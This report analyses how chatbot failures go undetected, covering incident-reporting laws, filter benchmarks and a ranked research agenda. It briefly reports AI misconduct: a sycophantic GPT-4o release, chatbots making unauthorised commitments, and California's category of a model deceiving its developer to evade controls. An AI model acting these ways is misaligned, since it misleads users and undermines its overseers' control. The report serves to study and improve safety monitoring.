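On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and on 16 January demanded that xAI stop producing such images. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against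 X under the EU's Digital Services Act. None of these steps established that X or xAI had broken the law.

Some of these victims can now use the US Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. An image edited to show the person in a bikini may not qualify. The requests could also serve as a monitoring signal, but only after somebody has found the image.

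### Privacy and the view into other companies' services

Investigating a failure usually requires reading the conversation, but users and businesses have good reasons to keep it private. Anthropic's engineers ran into this conflict during the server faults of 2025. The conflict is greater for business customers with zero data retention, under which the model's developer does not keep their prompts and replies.

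Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, according to the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November and can detect misuse spread across many requests. Customers keep the conversations and investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*).

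This could reveal stolen login details or a cyberattack without giving Anthropic a permanent copy of a bank's conversations. But it looks for misuse, so an airline would still need its own checks for wrong refund answers.

Leaving investigations to customers can also hide failures that they share. If the same model fault causes three bad replies at each of 100 companies, every company may dismiss its three as bad luck. Only the model's developer could see all 300, and even it may not have the data. Rao and colleagues note that developers often don't know how their models are used unless the companies deploying them monitor that use and report it, which privacy law or contracts may prevent. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central organisation to receive such reports.

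Companies could report a failure without sharing the full transcript. An airline might rewrite the question its chatbot mishandled without the customer's details and send it to the developer with the date, the model version and the number of similar cases. The developer could then try to reproduce the failure without learning who had asked.

### Incident-reporting laws

Popchanovska and colleagues classified the publicly reported responses to AI incidents in 6,893 database entries. In more than three-quarters, the response included legal action, restrictions, payments, denial or another type missing from the standard list of safety measures they started from. The reports do not establish that a promised action took place or that it worked.

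Laws requiring companies to report incidents to a regulator could fill some of this gap, but three major ones mostly cover much more serious events.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | In stages |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
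| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | For high-risk systems, usually 15 days, 10 after a death and 2 in some severe cases; for models, "without undue delay" |

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and that involves particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The second is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The third is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's law, as amended, closely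 follows these definitions.

The EU definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It covers any incident that directly or indirectly leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. But an ordinary customer-service chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so its operator would have no duty to report.

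The next table applies the wording of these laws to everyday failures. The EU column assumes that the provider has a duty to report. Regulators could interpret the clause on fundamental rights more broadly or narrowly.

| Everyday harm | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong refund rule or an invented court case | Outside | Usually outside |
| An unauthorised promise, such as a $1 car | Outside | Outside |
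| A leaked private conversation | Outside | Inside if it breaches data-protection duties |
| A demeaning or biased reply | Outside | Inside only if it breaches a rule such as a ban on discrimination |
| A sexualised image of a real person | Outside | Possibly inside, as a breach of rights |
| One user's suicide after months of conversation | Outside, unless loss of control or compromised weights caused it | Inside if the system contributed to the death |
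| Dependence without serious harm to health | Outside | Outside |
| Worse answers after an update | Outside | Outside, unless serious harm follows |

Even when a company must report, the public may learn little. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

A separate California law, SB 243, deals with more everyday harm. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will not include crises the chatbot failed to recognise.

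## Which tools miss which failures, and what to research first

The table below rates six families of tools against the eight classes of failure. Each entry has three marks, one for each condition for detection, in the order sampled, recognised and acted on. Y means usually, P means partly or sometimes, N means rarely, and a question mark means unknown. A dash means the tool seldom reaches that condition because it fails an earlier one. Automated graders have no column because they grade what other tools collect, so their errors lower the recognised mark in several columns.

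| Failure class | Benchmarks | Red teaming and simulated users | Whole-service tests | Message filters | Release tests | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information relied on | P Y ? | P P ? | P P ? | Y N – | P ? ? | P P N |
| Unintended commitment or action | N – – | ? ? ? | P ? ? | Y N – | ? ? ? | P P Y |
| Help with wrongdoing | Y P ? | Y Y P | Y ? ? | Y P P | Y P P | P P P |
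| Leakage | P ? ? | P Y ? | P ? ? | P N – | ? ? ? | ? ? Y |
| Abusive or biased output | P P ? | Y P ? | P ? ? | Y P Y | P P ? | Y P P |
| Cumulative harm | N – – | P P ? | N – – | P P N | P ? ? | Y P ? |
| Context mismatch | N – – | P P ? | P Y ? | P N – | ? ? ? | ? ? Y |
| Regression | P N – | ? ? ? | ? ? ? | Y N – | P P N | Y P Y |

No entry has three Ys. Many marks are based on only one or two cases, and another reader could reasonably rate some of them one step higher or lower. For example, the Y for acting on unintended commitments is based on one case, in which a supplier switched off a car dealer's chatbot.

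Sampling is marked unknown in eight of the 48 entries, recognition in 15 and action in 25. Researchers who test a filter or a grader usually stop after counting what it flagged, so there is little evidence about what happens after a flag.

### The entries that matter most

Filters check every message but detect few false answers or unauthorised promises. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this by running ten moderation systems on their 68 real failures and on 68 safe versions of the same conversations, with the chatbot's replies rewritten. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose language models a short description of each type of hazard and had them judge the whole conversation. The table shows the three general-purpose models and four of the ten moderation systems.

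| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The paper's false-positive rate column actually gives the share of each system's flags that were wrong, so the last column here uses the paper's counts instead.

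The general models had some advantages because their hazard descriptions came from the same incidents, their training data may have included news reports about those incidents, and GPT-4o had drafted the safe versions. All the systems date from early 2025 or earlier. Even so, the results suggest that language models can recognise many failures that the usual filters miss, although they are slower and cost more per message. The test is too small to show how many false alarms they would cause. Even a system that flagged none of the 68 safe versions could have a false-alarm rate of about 4%, or 40,000 in a million conversations.

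Context mismatch is also hard for filters. Kong had a language model write 65 unsafe education prompts based on 13 real incidents, such as a request for a way to cheat in a maths test. Three versions of the filter Llama Guard caught only 48% to 51% of them. Most of the prompts were about cheating, which the operator of a homework app may want to block but the operator of a general assistant for adults may not, so a filter needs information about the service it protects.

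For cumulative harm, the filter scores lowest on action. If the Raine family's complaint is correct, hundreds of flags led to no intervention, and a better classifier would not have fixed that.

Release tests have the same weakness with regressions. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic accepted a small loss that its tests had measured in Claude Code.

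Whole-service tests are the tool most likely to catch a wrong refund rule before a customer does. They get only a P because they depend on somebody asking the right question and keeping the expected answers up to date.

### Missing, weak and unused tools

Some failures have no adequate tool. Nobody has a validated way to detect user dependence that grows over months and many separate chats, since current simulations last 12 or 20 turns. Researchers first have to establish what harmful dependence looks like and which signals appear early enough to be useful.

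Other tools exist but perform poorly. Filters miss most misinformation and many privacy problems, and automated graders often fail to detect omissions in medical answers. Developers need shared test sets with expert labels so they can measure improvements and operators can compare products.

A third problem is that organisations leave working tools unused or ignore their results. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they had in use. It also cites a finding that 9% of AI health tools registered with the US medicines regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. More accurate detectors would do little for a company with no one to read the alerts. Such companies need clear responsibilities, staff, and a legal or commercial reason to act.

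A participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise pointed out that companies won't build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

Choosing the wrong remedy can waste most of the effort. Suppose a filter reads every conversation and recognises 90% of crises, but staff respond in time to 5% of its alerts. The service then handles 4.5% of crises in time (1 × 0.9 × 0.05). A perfect filter would raise that to 5%, while responding in time to half of the existing alerts would raise it to 45%.

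### A way to rank research

A research funder has to compare failures that differ in frequency and harm. A simple score is:

priority = severity × exposure × share undetected × chance that research helps

Severity is the average harm from one failure, in whatever unit the funder chooses. Exposure is the number of failures a year, and the share undetected is the fraction that no tool catches in time. The last factor is the probability that a study leads to a working remedy. The product estimates how much harm the research could prevent each year, assuming a successful remedy stops all the undetected failures. If the studies differ greatly in cost, the funder should also divide by cost.

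The next table uses invented numbers for two classes. One unit of severity is the harm from an ordinary wrong refund answer.

| | Wrong refund rules | Harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 500 |
| Failures a year | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Share undetected | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Chance that research helps | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Priority | 400,000 | 190,000 |

Wrong refund rules score about twice as high as harmful dependence on chatbots. But that ranking is uncertain, because nobody knows how many people become harmfully dependent, whereas a company can estimate its wrong answers by checking a sample. If the number of dependence cases could be anywhere from 200 to 20,000 a year, the score for dependence ranges from 19,000 to 1.9 million. The two scores are equal at about 4,200 dependence cases a year.

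If 200, 2,000 and 20,000 cases are equally likely, the average is 7,400, which gives dependence a score of 703,000 and ranks it above refund rules. A funder that used only its best guess would ignore this uncertainty and choose refund rules. It might be wiser than choosing either right away to pay first for a survey that narrows the range, because a modest study could settle a much larger spending decision.

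The severity figure is just as open to dispute, since people can disagree about whether one case of dependence is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as a wrong refund answer. In their review of 210 benchmarks, Yu and colleagues recommend basing severity on an established framework, such as the injury scale that trauma doctors use. Dependence has no equally well-established scale, so the funder should publish its weights and show how changing them affects the ranking.

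### Why incident counts can't set the order

Failures that people seldom detect deserve higher priority, but they also produce fewer reports. Suppose two types of failure are equally serious and each occur 1,000 times a year. If people report 10% of the first type and 0.1% of the second, a database would contain 100 incidents of the first and one of the second. Ranking failures by number of reports would send nearly all the money to those people already notice.

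In a collection of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues coded 316 as sexualisation and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn against concluding that sexualisation is the greater harm, because dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private.

Incident records are more useful as material for tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes using its records as starting points for new scenarios and to audit existing tests, as in its comparison with InjecAgent.

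### What others would do first

Stanley and Lettie propose collecting the results of LILAC's tool surveys in a shared repository, with benchmarks for each risk. The repository would show where tools are missing or weak, but not whether a company had bought a good filter and ignored its alerts.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for better benchmarks:

- On coverage, designers should state which risks they leave out, search for new ones, and treat known machine-learning problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety issues.
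- On risk, they should adjust scores for how often people ask each kind of question, justify their severity levels and report uncertainty.
- On measurement, they should define what they mean by safety, record exact versions and settings, draw on real conversations, and revise the test with the people it concerns.

A designer could start stating exclusions and recording versions this week. Drawing on real conversations is harder because of privacy. Most of the list would improve weak tests, but better tests can't make a company delay a launch. Benchmarks have plenty of room to improve, since only 38% of those reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

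Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods, from field studies to incident tracking, but don't rank these needs. They say the work is slow because reliable reference answers for live conversations are scarce and approval can take a long time. One participant said an organisation can take months to approve even a field study that is exempt from human-subjects rules.

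Jiao and colleagues put less faith in testing models. They propose five measures for children:

1. Turn off high-risk features, such as intimate role-play and voice cloning, by default for minors, and don't rely on users to state their own age.
2. Verify consent before a system creates or alters images of real people.
3. Require a child-specific assessment before high-stakes uses, such as in schools.
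4. Divide legal duties between the developers of models and the companies that deploy them.
5. Make companies disclose incidents, with details such as the child's age group.

Their strongest example is from Almendralejo in Spain, where pupils used an app to make nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no warning or age check aimed at its users' own safety would have protected them. A restriction on what the app could generate might have. The evidence for the whole programme is weaker, because their coding of causes is provisional and they say that the last two measures draw on other governance research rather than on their incidents.

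Restrictions also need testing. ChatGPT for Teens is the kind of design measure Jiao and colleagues favour, but testers who told ChatGPT they were 13 stayed in its adult mode. A rule that switches off a feature for minors protects only the minors the service identifies. If a feature offers children little benefit and nobody can reliably detect its harm, it makes sense to restrict it first and test the restriction afterwards.

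Williams and Scurrell argue that most AI tests assume a typical adult. They want outside organisations to evaluate AI for every stage of life through automated simulation, expert red teaming and monitoring after release. Four of their five vulnerability factors are higher in people over 65, including difficulty judging what a system is and the risk that it replaces human company. They find no protective rules designed specifically for older users. They propose this framework without a trial showing that it finds more failures, but it identifies a group that chatbot safety tests have largely overlooked.

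### Where research money is going

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) posted *Research on Chatbots and their Usage* (2026) in September. The agency wants studies of dependence, long-term use and delays in seeking professional care, as well as tests of safeguards. These topics are close to the largest gaps in the table. However, applicants have to compete through the agency's general programmes because the notice is not a dedicated funding call.

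In the same month, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for independent research on 13- to 17-year-olds, with up to $1 million per project. The topics include whether safeguards work. OpenAI says it values credible findings whether or not they favour AI companies. But it chooses the projects, may prefer research on ChatGPT, and doesn't require researchers to publish, so unfavourable results could stay out of public view.

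Demand for such money is high. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for work such as datasets, tests and scoring rubrics, and drew more than 1,000 applications.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, invited proposals by May 2026 for projects of up to $5 million on risks from frontier AI. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, it argues that evaluations "fail exactly where we need them most", including in long interactions and in conditions unlike those tested. It wants evaluations with predictive validity, meaning their results match what later happens in real use.

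These calls mostly favour health, teenagers and the most advanced models. Failures such as a small firm's chatbot misstating a refund rule or making an unauthorised promise do not fit these calls well, and the companies involved may not want to study them publicly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may also discourage AI companies from researching or publicising harms that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Public funders and consumer bodies are therefore better placed to pay for this research.

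### Five studies, in order

The order of the studies below is based on the gaps in the table and a judgement about which studies are most likely to change what companies do. The sample sizes and thresholds are suggestions.

1. Find out whether alarms lead to help. An operator could run 300 different crisis conversations from test accounts, all of which clinicians have agreed need a response, and trace each one from the filter's score to the message that a reviewer or parent receives. Success would be a suitable response within an hour in all 300 cases, which would put the upper bound on missed cases at about 1%. The operator would also need to run ordinary conversations to check that it wasn't alerting families needlessly. This study comes first because it is cheap, and any failure would show engineers where the alert was lost.

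2. Test a safeguard against cumulative harm. Researchers could randomly give half of a group of consenting heavy users a safeguard that responds to patterns across sessions, then measure dependence and loneliness after three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect, each half would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people. Success would be a clear improvement in dependence without more loneliness or less willingness to seek help. Clinicians could also read conversations that participants agreed to share, to estimate how common harmful dependence is and narrow the range that dominated the invented ranking.

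3. Measure whether up-to-date answer keys prevent wrong answers. Several airlines, shops and public agencies could randomly choose half of their policy topics and, for those topics, update the expected answers and rerun the tests whenever a rule changes. Experts would then check real replies on all the topics. If the usual error rate is 4%, showing a fall to 2% would take about 1,140 replies in each half, and more if errors cluster in a few topics. Success would be at least a halving of wrong answers that customers could act on.

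4. Complete MITRE's comparison of filters. An independent laboratory could test the main products on new failures from each of the eight classes and on at least 10,000 acceptable conversations from different services. It would set every filter to the same false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000, and publish the share of failures each one catches. Success would be a ranking that holds up on incidents collected after the products were chosen. Operators could then buy a filter for the failures they actually face.

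5. Check whether tests before release predict failures afterwards. Developers could deposit their forecasts with an outside body before each launch, and independent reviewers could compare them with a random sample of live conversations. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Success would be beating that simple assumption over five successive releases, including for failures that became more common.

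The second study may well prevent the most harm, and it ranks below the first only because nobody yet knows whether such a safeguard would work. A funder with enough money should start both studies at once.

### Could better tests make things worse?

Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security. A company may treat a rising score as proof of safety and offer its chatbot to more people, including more vulnerable ones. If better testing halves the failure rate but the company then triples the chatbot's use, the number of failures rises by 50%.

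Scores can also improve without any benefit to users. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The harm people experience may not have halved, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm.

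The objection is a good reason to judge tests by their effects. The studies above of alarms, safeguards and answer keys measure responses to crises, changes in users' lives and wrong answers to customers, so a higher benchmark score would not count as success. Companies could also decide in advance which test result would delay a launch, and report how many launches they delayed. If a test never changes a decision, its budget would be better spent elsewhere.

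Abandoning tests would not remove the false sense of security, because companies could still cite satisfied users and growing sales. OpenAI had both for the flattering GPT-4o, and its experts' doubts were the evidence against release. The objection is strongest where a company uses a test to justify offering a risky feature that few people need. The company should have to keep that feature switched off until it can show that it is safe for the people who will use it.
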